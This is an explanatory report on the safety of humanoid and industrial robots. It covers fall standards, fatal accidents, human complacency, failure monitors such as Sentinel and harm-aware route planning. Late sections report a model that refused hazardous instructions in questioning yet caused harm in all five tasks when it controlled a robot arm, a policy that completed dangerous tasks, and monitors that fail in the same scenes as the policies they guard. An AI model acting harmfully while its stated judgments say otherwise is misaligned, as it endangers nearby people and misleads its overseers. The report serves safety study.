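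Level e allows the function that keeps the robot upright to fail dangerously at most once in 10 million hours. All Digit robots combined have run for 65,000 hours. Brandt writes that few humanoids, if any, come with credible claims about their stability, and that even reaching level c is "far from trivial".

Agility's design may not need to keep Digit upright this reliably. If the robot kneels before anyone comes within reach, it can fall more often at other times without hurting people. The functions that detect people and make the robot kneel would then have to meet the required level instead. That could be easier than building a robot that almost never falls, but a level d controller would still be one level below what the graph requires. Agility could argue that level d is enough if people seldom came near the robot, but the purpose of removing the barriers is to let Digit work near people.

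### ISO 25785-1

No published safety standard covers this kind of fall. Prather and Keller call stability the critical bottleneck and say that existing robot standards mostly assume a machine that is fixed in place or stays upright without actively balancing. A committee of the standards body ISO is writing ISO 25785-1 to cover robots that can fall this way.

The draft covers industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability". ISO defines these as robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. They include two-legged and four-legged robots and robots that balance on wheels. The draft applies only to workplaces that keep the public out or restrict its access, so it doesn't cover robots in shops or homes. It also excludes robots that a person steers continuously, extreme conditions such as freezers, and dangerous loads such as molten metal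 or acid.

Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 will cover how companies integrate it into a particular job, presumably including where people walk and what the robot carries. A robot could therefore comply with Part 1 and still be unsafe in a narrow aisle.

Work on the standard began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a robot component supplier that takes part in the working group. That timetable would mean publication around the middle of 2028, although Automation World allowed for up to four years. By June 2026 the text had reached the committee draft stage, in which national delegations comment on it. It still needs a wider vote and final approval.

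Novanta says that the group wants to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them. This would allow both Agility's approach, in which the robot kneels near people, and robots that fall very rarely, but it makes the tests for those outcomes more important. Agility proposed the standard, and one of its employees, Kevin Reese, leads the project. He also helps lead the US delegation, as does Federico Vicentini of Boston Dynamics.

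### The makers' reply and where Digit 5 stands

In May 2025 Wise said there were "zero 'cooperatively safe' humanoid robots". The executive in the McKinsey interview says of the same problem, "we have solved it", and promises that the next generation of Digit will be cooperatively safe. Boston Dynamics also makes such claims, listing "fenceless guarding" and human detection among Atlas's safety features.

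A commenter who appears to speak for Agility replied to Brooks that workcells are an accepted way to use any robot, so humanoids can be useful before anyone solves the problem of falling. The commenter called a 24-month plan to move the robots out of workcells, in industrial settings only, "a conservative timeline". Brooks replied that all future timelines are conservative until they are not. Both could turn out to be right. Brooks predicts that nobody will certify walking robots to work among people until someone invents a safer kind, and a robot that kneels when people approach might count as one.

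The company has strong financial reasons to keep to its plan. It took in about $1.8 million in 2025 and had an operating loss of $140 million, according to Claims Journal. It also has more than $300 million in orders, but 凤凰网 notes that these depend on meeting product specifications and delivery dates.

secwatch.observer's *Agility Robotics-Churchill XI SPAC set to close Nov 4* (2026), a summary of a filing with the US financial regulator, gives the latest schedule. Selected customers should receive Digit 5 in the first half of 2027, and general sales should begin by the end of that year. Even the general release would come before ISO 25785-1 if both keep to their timetables.

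Agility does not appear to have announced a safety certificate for Digit 5. It is using Nvidia's accredited inspection laboratory to check the robot's safety software, AI and cybersecurity against existing standards, but Nvidia also supplies the system under inspection. Nvidia describes its inspection as a step before final certification by an independent body such as TÜV Rheinland.

The first customers could keep their barriers for a while to learn how often Digit 5 fails. The robot would work behind transparent walls with its detection switched on, and the customer would record every fall, every failed attempt to kneel and every passer-by the network missed.

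## Fatal accidents with industrial robots, and people as the last safeguard

Humanoid robots have not been in use long enough to show how serious accidents with them usually happen. Industrial robots have a much longer record, and in many of the fatal accidents the robot hit someone who had come to deal with a minor fault.

### Three deaths

Robert Williams, aged 25, died in January 1979 at a Ford plant in Michigan, in an automated storage area where robotic vehicles moved parts between racks. According to the Michigan Court of Appeals in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1987), he went to the third level to investigate a malfunction in the storage system, and a transfer vehicle struck him from behind and crushed him. Posch (2026), in *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*, writes instead that he was fetching parts by hand because the inventory system had a problem. In both accounts,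 he was there because the system wasn't working properly.

Litton, which built the system, alleged that Ford let Williams in without a lockout in place and without the training Litton provided. A lockout keeps a machine's power off while someone works on it, usually with a padlock whose key that person keeps. According to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*, Williams's family said the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise. A jury awarded the family $10 million against Litton, which settled for less without admitting negligence.

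The appeal courts ruled only on whether Ford had to reimburse Litton, so they did not decide between these accounts. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1989) calls the machine that hit him "malfunctioning" but doesn't identify a fault, so the machine may have been doing its normal work. *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) notes that it kept working and that another 30 minutes passed before anyone found him.

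The robot in a US accident on 29 March 2018 was clearly doing its task. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* gives the account from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator. A 63-year-old worker entered a cell with three robots, adjusted a sensor, and asked the operator to restart the equipment to check the repair. The robots completed two cycles normally. During the third, the worker stepped into one robot's area, and the arm came down and pushed the worker's head onto a jig, a frame that holds parts in place.

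Nothing stopped that robot when a person came within its reach. It is unclear whether the cell lacked an interlock for this or the worker got past one. The two good cycles were evidence that the repair had worked, but they gave no information about whether the robot would stop for a person.

In November 2023 a robot killed a robotics company employee in his forties at a produce distribution centre in South Gyeongsang province, South Korea. The robot lifted boxes of peppers onto pallets, according to the news agency Yonhap. The man was checking its sensor before a test run, which a sensor problem had delayed by two days. The arm seized him and pressed him against the conveyor belt, apparently because the robot did not distinguish him from a box. If so, its perception failed, but the arm moved as intended. Early news reports did not establish what barriers or interlocks the site had, but the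 arm still had power while he was within reach.

### What the statistics count

Layne looked for robot-related deaths in a national census of fatal work injuries, which draws on death certificates, investigation reports and news stories. The census has no separate code for robots, so he searched its descriptions for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless", then read each match to confirm that a robot was involved.

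He found 41 deaths in 26 years, or about 1.6 a year. In 32 of them, a robot moving under its own power struck or caught the person. At least 24 of the 41 people (59%) died during maintenance. The descriptions specify the kind of maintenance for 17 of those deaths, and in 12 of those 17, the person was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting.

The true share is probably higher, because some descriptions are too short to show what the person was doing. Maintenance appears in 42% of the deaths up to 2004 and 73% of the later ones. The increase could be real, or it could be because the census allowed much longer descriptions from 2011. OSHA also cites older studies from Sweden and Japan, which found that many robot accidents happened during programming, repair, testing or setup rather than normal operation.

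Even the death toll depends on how "robot" is defined. NIOSH, the research institute where Layne works, had earlier reported 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015, while he found 41 in a period two years longer.

LexisNexis (2015) cites a study that found machines of all kinds killed about 770 US workers a year, so robots would account for roughly 0.2% of such deaths. This doesn't show that robots are safer than other machines, because there are far fewer of them and fences keep most people away. A fair comparison would need deaths per hour that people spend within a robot's reach, and Layne's data do not include those hours. He notes that yearly robot installations worldwide rose from about 50,000 in 1993 to about 400,000 in 2017, while US deaths stayed at seven to nine in each period of about five years. Deaths per robot have therefore probably fallen, though better fencing could explain that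 as easily as better robots.

OSHA's severe injury reports are one source on injuries that people survive. Employers must file them when an accident at work puts someone in hospital or causes the loss of a limb, a finger or an eye. In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024) analysed the descriptions of 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022. They recommend guards and collision-avoidance systems that can detect a single hand or foot, and say that measures that take effect after contact should focus on finger amputations. A sensor that reliably detects a standing person could still miss fingers in a gripper.

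Insurance claims also cover milder injuries. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, searched the state's claims by keyword, and three reviewers checked each of the 2,399 matches and confirmed 1,076 as robot-related.

| Kind of claim | Claims | Share of claims | Share of cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 days off work | 917 | 85.2% | 9% | $816 |
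| 8 or more days off work | 159 | 14.8% | 91% | $47,526 |
| Permanent total disability (included in the row above) | 6 | 0.6% | 49% | $677,737 |

Six people's claims account for about half of the cost, much as damaged goods were the largest part of the hypothetical bill for Amazon's stowing robot. The median claim cost only $532. An employer that tried to reduce the number of claims would work mainly on cuts and bruises, the most common injuries, and could leave the risk of injuries like the six worst almost unchanged.

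At least 19% of the claims involved a robot that was switched off, such as when people strained their backs moving robot equipment. Falls, slips and trips made up 11% of claims but 30% of the cost. Performance levels don't cover injuries like these.

Suresh and colleagues class 76% of the claims as involving collaborative work. That category covers anyone working with a robot on jobs such as welding and material handling, so the 76% is not the share of injuries caused by force-limited arms. Yearly claims fell by 51% over the two decades, but the researchers could not calculate a claim rate because they lacked reliable employee numbers.

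There is little public data on injuries by humanoids. All three studies end before many humanoids worked in factories. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for the keyword "robot" run from January 2019 to February 2024 and list 20 accidents, none with a humanoid in its title. The keyword search is also imprecise, since one of the nine deaths it returned was from natural causes. The humanoid incidents described earlier, the punched refrigerator in Gruendel's complaint and the Digit that fell near Brooks, injured nobody. Because many humanoids still work behind barriers, even a complete record with no injuries would be weak evidence of how they behave near people.

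### From minor stoppages to serious injuries

A harmless stoppage can still bring someone within reach of the machine. A 45-year-old warehouse worker died this way in December 2015, according to eLCOSH's *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018). Strips of plastic wrap often tore off pallets and stuck to the forks of the warehouse's driverless forklifts. When a strip hung in front of the safety sensor, the forklift detected it as an obstacle and stopped, which colleagues said happened frequently.

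The man probably knelt under the raised forks, outside the sensor's field, to pull a strip away. He had not put the forklift into emergency stop, so when the obstacle was gone, the system reset itself and the forks came down on him. Automatic recovery usually keeps people away from a robot, but here it made the robot move as soon as he had fixed the problem by hand.

Other workers have died in similar ways. In June 2016, Regina Allen Elsea, aged 20, entered a robotic station at an Alabama car parts plant to clear a sensor fault after the line had stopped. The robot restarted abruptly and crushed her, according to Claims Journal's *OSHA Cites Alabama Plant for Hazards After Robotic Machine Kills Woman* (2016). OSHA cited her employer, Ajin, for lacking procedures to keep machinery from starting during maintenance. Michigan State University describes a case in which a transfer robot killed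 a man who had entered its cell without putting his own lock on the gate key. His colleagues already knew that the robot had "issues" when its sensors failed to detect a part.

An invented example shows how much the number of stoppages can matter. A robot behind a fence stacks boxes for 2,000 hours a year and makes 500 attempts an hour. Someone has to go in to clear each jam, and locking off the power first takes three minutes. People skip this step more often when they have to do it every hour. If they skip it, there is a 1 in 2,000 chance that the robot restarts while they are inside, and half of these restarts cause a serious injury.

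| | A jam every hour | A jam every ten hours |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 99.8% | 99.98% |
| Entries per year | 2,000 | 200 |
| Time spent on locking | 100 hours | 10 hours |
| Share of entries without a lock | 5% | 1% |
| Entries without a lock | 100 | 2 |
| Serious injuries per year | 0.025 | 0.0005 |

A robot that jams hourly seriously injures someone about once in 40 years, so a company with 200 of them should expect five such injuries a year. If the robots jammed a tenth as often, the company should expect one every ten years. The jams themselves are harmless in both cases, and an unlocked robot is equally likely to restart. Injuries fall by a factor of 50 because people go in a tenth as often and are a fifth as likely to skip the lock when they do. The fivefold reduction is a guess about behaviour. If people were equally likely to skip the lock in both cases, injuries would fall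 only tenfold.

A company can reduce the danger to people who deal with a robot's failures without making the robot more reliable. At ten drops an hour, workers would have to enter the area around Amazon's stowing robot only once an hour, instead of ten times, if they collected the dropped items together. The US health agency CDC recommends diagnostic instruments that let staff do as much troubleshooting as possible from outside the robot's reach. For any non-routine work, Layne stresses shutting off all power to the robot and locking it out.

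Lockout is harder to apply to a general-purpose robot that works without barriers. There is no gate to open, so nothing marks the moment when a colleague stops walking past the robot and starts working on it. A standing humanoid falls without power, so it would have to kneel or hang from a support before its power is cut. A robot with a jammed leg may be unable to kneel, and someone would then have to approach it while its motors still had power.

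### Whether a co-worker can catch the rest

Companies may hope that an attentive colleague will stop the robot when everything else fails. CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*, for example, advises employers to consider a spotter, a second person who assists the operator, as well as a proximity warning system. A spotter may work well for a short, risky job, but someone who works beside a robot all day has their own work to do.

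The accident reports give little support to this hope. When a robot arm killed the maintenance worker Kenji Urada in Japan in 1981, his colleagues did not know how to turn it off, according to Posch. In December 2024 an 18-year-old went into a robot's enclosure to clean a sensor, and the sensors at the entrance correctly stopped the robot. A co-worker who did not know he was inside then undid the stop by resetting the machine from the control panel, according to SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock*.

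Even someone who knows the danger has to notice it in time, and people get worse at noticing things that rarely happen. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did.

Automation complacency is the tendency to check a machine less when it usually works. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, volunteers steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engines. They caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability alternated between high and low. They did much better when watching the system was their only task.

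Neither experiment involved a robot, and in both, failures were far more common than dangerous robot failures should be. Robot A in the earlier example dropped a load near people once in 100,000 attempts. Nobody can watch that many lifts closely, so a worker beside it might well miss more than 30% of such drops, though the experiments didn't measure this.

Complacency cancels part of the benefit of a better robot. Suppose a robot makes ten dangerous movements a year and its co-worker stops 80% of them in time, leaving two. Engineers then make these movements ten times rarer, but the co-worker, who now sees only one a year, grows complacent and stops only 30%. That leaves 0.7 a year, so the worker is safer, but by a factor of less than three. A company that assumed its staff would still catch 80% would expect 0.2 a year, which is too low by a factor of 3.5.

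A co-worker who notices the movement may still be too late to stop it. An arm moving at 2 metres a second travels 2 metres in the second it takes to press a stop button, and people may be slower to press it if they have a target of zero interventions.

People may also move closer to a robot as they become familiar with it. The training company OSHAcademy warns that workers get so used to a robot's repeated motions that they assume they know where it will go next and stand in its way. OSHAcademy offers no measurements, but its warning is consistent with the 2018 death, in which the worker watched two cycles and stepped in during the third. The assumption is more dangerous with a learned policy because the robot may take a different path each time.

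### How people judge a robot after it fails

A co-worker's caution depends partly on how reliable the robot seems. Two experiments published in 2026 tested how failures change that impression.

In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 326 people watched online videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a disposable water bottle in the bin. Each person saw one of 11 opening videos, then two in which the robot succeeded. Before each video, participants bet $2 on either the robot or a coin toss and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers combined the two answers into a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to 5 (very confident in the robot).

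| What the robot did in the opening video | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle instead of gripping it | −3.40 |
| Froze for 15 seconds and gave up | −2.46 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 |
| Threw away a stapler | −0.67 |
| Threw away a reusable thermos | +0.19 |

This order has little to do with severity. Freezing delays the task by a few seconds, whereas throwing away someone's thermos could lose it for good, yet only freezing clearly reduced confidence. Of those who saw the thermos go into the bin, 42% thought the robot had succeeded. However, the evidence that the type of failure matters is weak, because each video had only about 30 viewers and the result narrowly missed the researchers' threshold for significance after correction for multiple tests.

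Later success had a much clearer effect. If the robot failed and then completed the task in the same video, people rated it about as highly as if it had never failed. After the two further successes, 95% of all participants bet on the robot with a confidence of at least 3. The bet was sensible, since even a robot that had failed once had now succeeded twice. Relying on past successes in this way is risky next to a real machine, because a worker may see thousands of them without learning anything about a dangerous failure that happens once in several years.

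In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) had 54 people, mostly students and university staff, solve six puzzles with a one-armed robot in a laboratory. Each person took turns with the robot to place pieces on a printed outline. In three of the puzzles, the researchers made the robot freeze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place, or move its arm without having gripped the piece. Eighteen people saw the same failure three times, and the other 36 saw each kind once.

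Trust fell from 6.66 to 5.69 on a seven-point scale after the first failure, and the number of later failures had no significant effect. Whether the robot repeated one kind of failure or varied them also made no significant difference to trust. People who saw varied failures rated the robot as less intelligent than people who saw repeated ones did after the second failure, but not after the third.

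What the robot said about its mistakes mattered more. It either said nothing, apologised vaguely that something might have gone wrong, or apologised by naming the error and, where possible, corrected it. After a failed grip or a misplaced piece, both kinds of apology led to much higher trust than silence did, with no significant difference between them. The vague apology did not correct the error or make the next failure less likely. A manufacturer could therefore make its robot seem more trustworthy without making it safer, and a co-worker who trusts it more may watch it less.

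Neither study measured whether people notice a dangerous movement and stop it. Tabatabaei and colleagues chose failures that could not hurt anyone and told participants not to touch anything while the robot moved. Violette and colleagues acknowledge that online results may not carry over to meeting a robot in person, and that their viewers could not interrupt it. Someone who watches three short videos knows they are there to judge the robot, has no other work to do and can lose at most $6. A factory worker hears the robot over other machines, sees it out of the corner of their eye for months, and may have a supervisor who dislikes stoppages. A video can't show how the worker's attention changes over those months, or whether they would reach the stop button.

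A factory could test this directly by staging harmless faults at random times, such as having the robot reach slowly towards an empty, marked-off area, and counting how many its staff stop. Airport security does something similar when it inserts fake images of weapons into X-ray scans. But the drills would keep people alert by making faults more common. If a factory staged one every week and its staff caught 90%, they would probably catch less than 90% of real faults after the drills ended.

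## Robots that detect their own failures or reduce the harm

A person who works beside a robot will probably miss many of its rare failures, so some researchers use software to detect them. Others assume that some failures will always go undetected, and plan the robot's movements so that a failure does little harm.

### Comparing one plan with the next

Agia describes Sentinel, a monitor for learned policies. It works with policies that plan a short series of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again. In a test on a real robot, the policy planned 16 movements at a time and carried out 4, so each plan overlapped with the next by 12. Sentinel uses this overlap to detect when the policy is going wrong.

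1. Each time the policy plans, Sentinel makes it generate a batch of possible plans instead of one.
2. Sentinel compares the new batch with the previous one over the movements they share. Single plans would be misleading because a task may have several good solutions. A robot can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, but one that keeps switching between the two may hit it.
3. Sentinel adds up the differences since the start of the attempt. The total grows faster when the policy is failing.
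4. It raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold. Agia set the threshold so that about 95% of a sample of successful attempts stayed below it.
5. Meanwhile, a vision-language model, which can answer questions about video, receives about one image per second, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit. It writes its own questions about what has happened, answers them, and classifies the attempt as fine or failing.
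6. The robot stops if either check raises an alarm.

The video check is meant to catch policies that are consistently wrong, such as one that stalls or steadily moves an object to the wrong place. In simulations of such failures, comparing plans alone caught 44%, and adding the video check raised that to 93%.

| Task | Check | Failures missed | Successes flagged as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a box (simulated) | Plans | 1% | 6% |
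| | Video | 23% | 9% |
| | Both | 0% | 13% |
| Pushing a chair under a table (real robot) | Plans | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| | Video | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| | Both | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Ten failures is a small sample, since a monitor that misses a quarter of all failures would still have about a 6% chance of catching all ten.

Agia also tested monitors that raise an alarm when the camera view looks unlike earlier successful attempts. When he changed the size of the box, the policy still closed it 41% of the time, but these monitors flagged every one of those successes. A monitor that compared plans flagged only 7% of them. Much of what a general-purpose robot encounters will be unfamiliar, so a monitor that stopped it for every new box would make it useless.

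### False alarms and late alarms

The 5% setting limits false alarms from the plan check if new attempts resemble the sample. It does not guarantee a limit on missed failures, because that would require calibrating on a sample of failures.

Even a modest rate of false alarms becomes a nuisance when failures are rare. The arm in the earlier example makes 60 attempts an hour and fails in 10% of them. If the two checks performed as they did in the box-closing results, together they would catch all six failures an hour but also stop seven good attempts. If better training raised the success rate to 99%, there would be about 13 false alarms for each real one, and staff would have good reason to switch the monitor off.

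A monitor like this is also far too weak to be a safety function. Agia reports that Sentinel caught just over 97% of failures across all his tests. The same arm moved dangerously towards a person 0.06 times an hour. If the monitor missed 3% of those movements and caught the rest in time, one would get through about every 560 hours. One got through about every million hours with independent speed monitoring at the weak end of level d.

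Many of Sentinel's alarms would come too late, because it detects failures as they happen and does not predict them. Its video model, GPT-4o, took 14 seconds on average to answer. Agia accepts this delay because a stalled robot is not urgent, but stopping the arm does not help if a load has already slipped from the gripper.

### Stopping, retrying and asking for help

Sentinel only stops the robot, and a person or another system has to determine what happens next. Stopping is a reasonable default for a robot arm on a workbench, but less so for one holding a hot pan over someone's lap.

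Retrying makes sense if the failure was recoverable. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind model that monitors video of a robot's work and can retry a failed step without restarting the whole task. To do this, it has to track the robot's progress. When the developers divided tasks into five stages, the model identified the correct stage in 57.4% of cases. Its estimates of when a critical event occurred, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee, were off by an average of 0.96 seconds. A robot that misjudges the stage or the timing could repeat a step it has already finished, for example by pouring coffee into a full cup.

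A robot can avoid some of these mistakes by asking a person for help. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind now tests whether its models can predict that a task is impossible and ask for help when they are uncertain. But every request brings someone within the robot's reach, so the robot should put down its load before it asks.

### A formula for harmless failure

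A different approach is needed for sudden failures, when there is no time to react. Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues (2026), in *Failing Gracefully*, propose choosing the robot's route in advance so that a failure at any point along it would do little damage. Like the American guideline TR R15.306, their method assumes that the failure will happen and leaves out how often. The planner looks for the route with the lowest total of

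movement cost + w × (P₁ × S₁ + P₂ × S₂ + …)

added up over every time step. P is the chance that a failure at that moment would cause a harmful contact between one part of the robot and one person or object nearby. S is the severity of that contact, and w sets how much harm counts against efficiency. The robot has three parts in this calculation: its body, the object it carries, and the contents of that object. A mug and the coffee in it can therefore have different severities.

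The program estimates P by measuring how much the carried object overlaps with whatever lies beneath it when viewed from above. If nothing overlaps, P is zero.

Nguyen and colleagues also built FailBench, a simulator for studying what happens after a fault. It can lock a joint, cut its power, weaken the grip, add errors to a sensor or drain the battery, either suddenly or gradually. It changes the simulated machine itself, for example by reducing a motor's strength, then records each contact and its force.

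The team has so far tested the formula only on dropped objects. A simulated arm picked up one object and placed it on another, with fragile or less fragile objects nearby. A hit on a fragile object counted 10 points, and a hit on a less fragile one counted 2. The team scored four ready-made paths with the formula, then simulated each path 60 times with a 25% chance of a drop, or about 15 drops per path.

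| Path | Joint movement | Harm predicted by the formula | Average harm in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | 1.280 | 0.430 | 5.6 |
| Pink | 1.359 | 0.363 | 0.4 |
| Light blue | 1.567 | 0.347 | 3.33 |
| Green | 1.958 | 0.236 | 0.27 |

The pink path needed 6% more movement than the shortest path and reduced harm by 93%. The green path needed 53% more movement than the shortest path but reduced harm by 95%, only two percentage points more than the pink path.

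With w set to 1, as in the experiment, the formula still gives the lowest total to the orange path, which did the most harm. Raising w above about 1.2 would give the pink path the lowest total, and raising it above about 4.7 would give the green path the lowest. Some predictions were also poor. The light blue path was predicted to do slightly less harm than the pink one but did eight times as much in simulation. Nguyen and colleagues blame their simple geometric model, though with so few drops, chance may also have contributed. The experiment shows that the choice of path can greatly affect the harm done, but it does not yet show that a robot can find the right path by itself.

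### A pan of boiling water

Suppose a household robot carries a pan of boiling water from the stove to the sink once a day while a small child plays on the kitchen floor. The direct route takes 8 seconds, and during 3 of them a spill would have a 50% chance of burning the child. A route around the kitchen table takes 14 seconds, and during 2 of them the chance is 5%. The robot drops the pan once in every 100,000 seconds of carrying. These numbers are invented, and the table shows what they would mean for 10,000 homes.

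| | Direct route | Route around the table |
|---|---|---|
| Time per trip | 8 s | 14 s |
| Spills per year | 292 | 511 |
| Children burned per year | 55 | 4 |

The longer route raises the failure rate by 75%, because the robot holds the pan for longer, but reduces the number of burns by 93%. A buyer who compared only spills would wrongly choose the shorter route, which causes far more burns.

The formula can also choose the wrong route, depending on w. In this example it picks the longer route only if preventing one burn is worth more than about 119 hours of the robot's time. Nobody would knowingly value it at less, but a designer who picks a round number for w may do so by accident. It would be safer to set a limit on the risk to a person and have the planner take the quickest route within it. If no route met the limit, the robot could wait for the child to leave, let the water cool or put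 a lid on the pan.

### Hazards that nobody listed

The designers of a single-task machine can work out most of this before they install it. Engineers wrote the grip checks in Amazon's stowing robot for that one job. A general-purpose robot may carry a pan in the morning and a drill in the afternoon, past people its designers know nothing about. If it handles 200 kinds of object that could each fall on 50 kinds of person or thing, the formula needs 10,000 severity values. Even these would change with the circumstances, because hot water becomes less dangerous as it cools and a visitor may bring a baby.

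Nguyen and colleagues entered the severities by hand, but they suggest that vision-language models could estimate them from camera images. Severities can also come from simulated damage. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, describes OopsieVerse, which converts contact forces, temperature changes and spilled liquids into a measure of damage that a policy can learn from. Such work is rare, according to the survey.

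A robot can cause some of the worst outcomes without malfunctioning, by doing what someone told it to. *HazardArena* (2026) tested this with a real robot arm and a learned policy called π0. The researchers trained the policy on harmless tasks, then told it to do dangerous tasks that required similar movements, such as mixing cleaning products. It completed 46.0% of the harmless tasks and 39.6% of the dangerous ones.

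Those dangerous attempts were successes by the usual measure. Some of the others failed only because the arm lost its grip or its errors accumulated, so better handling would have made this robot more dangerous. After the researchers added examples of refusal to the training, the robot completed 0.4% of the dangerous tasks and 47.4% of the harmless ones. The change made it much safer without making it less useful, although the test covered only five groups of tasks.

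### What robot models recognise

ASIMOV is Google DeepMind's series of tests of whether AI models understand physical danger. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, which is based on reports from US hospital emergency departments. In one scene, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model has to name the likely injury, grade its severity and say whether a proposed action would help.

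The leading models of September 2025 named the likely injury in 92.3% of written scenes on average. They did worse at judging actions, with best scores of 74% on whether an action would make things safer or more dangerous and 66% on how severe the risk would be afterwards. Every family of models did worse on video than on text, and GPT-5's accuracy fell by 40%.

The models did worst at respecting the limits of a particular robot. A typical instruction set a limit of 10 kg for each arm and required both arms for anything between 10 and 20 kg. When asked to point to the objects in a picture that the robot could handle, the models broke the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Smaller models generally scored lower than large ones, which is a problem because a robot that must react quickly may need a model small enough to run on board. Giving the models more time to reason helped, but a robot cannot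 always wait for them to finish.

Newer models do better on at least some of these tests. Hansen and Xu report gains in following safety instructions and detecting people, but their text doesn't give the scores. In November 2026 Google DeepMind released a test with hundreds of dangerous requests disguised as normal ones. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for Gemini Robotics ER 2. A different model moves the robot's arms. Google DeepMind wrote the tests and sells the models, so results from outside the company would be more convincing.

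A model that recognises a hazard in a question may still act dangerously when it controls a robot. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review of AI agents in the physical world, cites a test in which researchers asked a model beforehand whether it would carry out 30 instructions. The model declined all 15 hazardous instructions and none of the 15 harmless ones. The review also cites an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra controlled a physical arm and produced the harmful outcome in all five tasks. Each task was tried only once, but five out of five is hard to attribute to chance.

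An added safeguard can help. The survey reports that with one called LEASH, four of six models caused no observed harm on a physical robot, though the other two did cause harm. The robot still completed 84.6% of tasks safely, and the tasks took less than 2% longer.

### When the monitor and the policy fail together

The main objection to these methods is that the safeguard is often a learned model too, and may fail in the same scenes as the policy it guards. If glare hides a child from the camera, the policy may steer the robot towards the child, the monitor may raise no alarm and the planner may treat the floor as empty.

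Sentinel's results show a mild form of this problem. Its plan check relies only on the policy's output, so a policy that is consistently wrong can pass, and the check missed more than half of such failures. The measured miss rates include these shared mistakes, but only for the conditions tested. Suppose a monitor missed 3% of failures in the laboratory, but in a customer's home glare causes a fifth of all failures and also prevents the monitor from detecting them. If the monitor still misses 3% of the other failures, it misses about 22% overall.

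One option is to make the safeguard as different from the policy as possible. Agia's video check uses another model, trained on other data, and covers the whole attempt instead of the next few movements. This raised the share of steady failures caught from 44% to 93%. Separate cameras would help further, because a dirty lens on a shared camera can obscure the same things from both models.

Developers also reply that learned safeguards are only one layer of protection. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, describes models that reason about safety and can trigger simpler systems beneath them, such as collision avoidance. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* says the feature that stops the robot when a person enters its area is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". *ARC* (2026), a proposal for certifying robots, argues that passing Google DeepMind's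 tests is necessary but does not certify a whole robot for a particular site.

A circuit that needs no information about the scene can limit speed and force, which seems a good safeguard against collisions but a weak one against the hazards that set general-purpose robots apart. For example, a robot arm can pour bleach into the wrong bucket slowly and gently, without exceeding any force limit. Preventing this requires recognising the bleach, which at present only a learned model or a person can do.

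Designers can reduce the risk by keeping some hazards out of the robot's reach. A robot with a temperature sensor in its gripper could refuse to handle anything above 50°C without having to recognise a pan, and a locked cupboard keeps bleach away from both the robot and the child. Each restriction also stops the robot from doing a job that the owner may have bought it to do.

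## How much testing shows that a dangerous failure is rare

Monitors, carefully planned routes and locked cupboards lower the risk, but someone still has to show that the remaining dangerous failures are rare enough. A high success rate in a laboratory is weak evidence that they are.

*ACE-CaP-0* (2026), published in November, reports one of the better recent results. Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model from Anthropic, wrote programs for a robot with two arms and three cameras. It tried each program on the robot, revised it after failures, and could ask a person to guide the arms through the task. The researchers then froze the programs and tested them without help from the model or a person. They ran 30 trials of each of eight tasks, such as plugging in a charger, unscrewing a bottle cap and putting a pair of shoes in a box. The robot succeeded in 221 of the 240 trials, or 92.1%.

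Another 240 trials would probably give a slightly different figure. If a robot succeeds in a share p of n trials, chance typically moves the result by the square root of p × (1 − p) / n, which here is 1.7 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far in each direction and contains the true rate in 95% of such experiments. With a correction for rates near 100%, the interval runs from about 88% to 95%.

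That range treats all 240 trials as alike, but the robot plugged in the charger 30 times out of 30 and packed bags of bread only 25 times out of 30. For the bread alone, the interval for the success rate is 66% to 93%. The study also doesn't grade the 19 failures by severity, so they could all have been harmless.

### The rule of three

Suppose they were, and that no dangerous failure happened in any of the 240 trials. The true rate could still be above zero. If each trial has a probability p of a dangerous failure, the chance of n trials in a row without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that the test leaves plausible is the one at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

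(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

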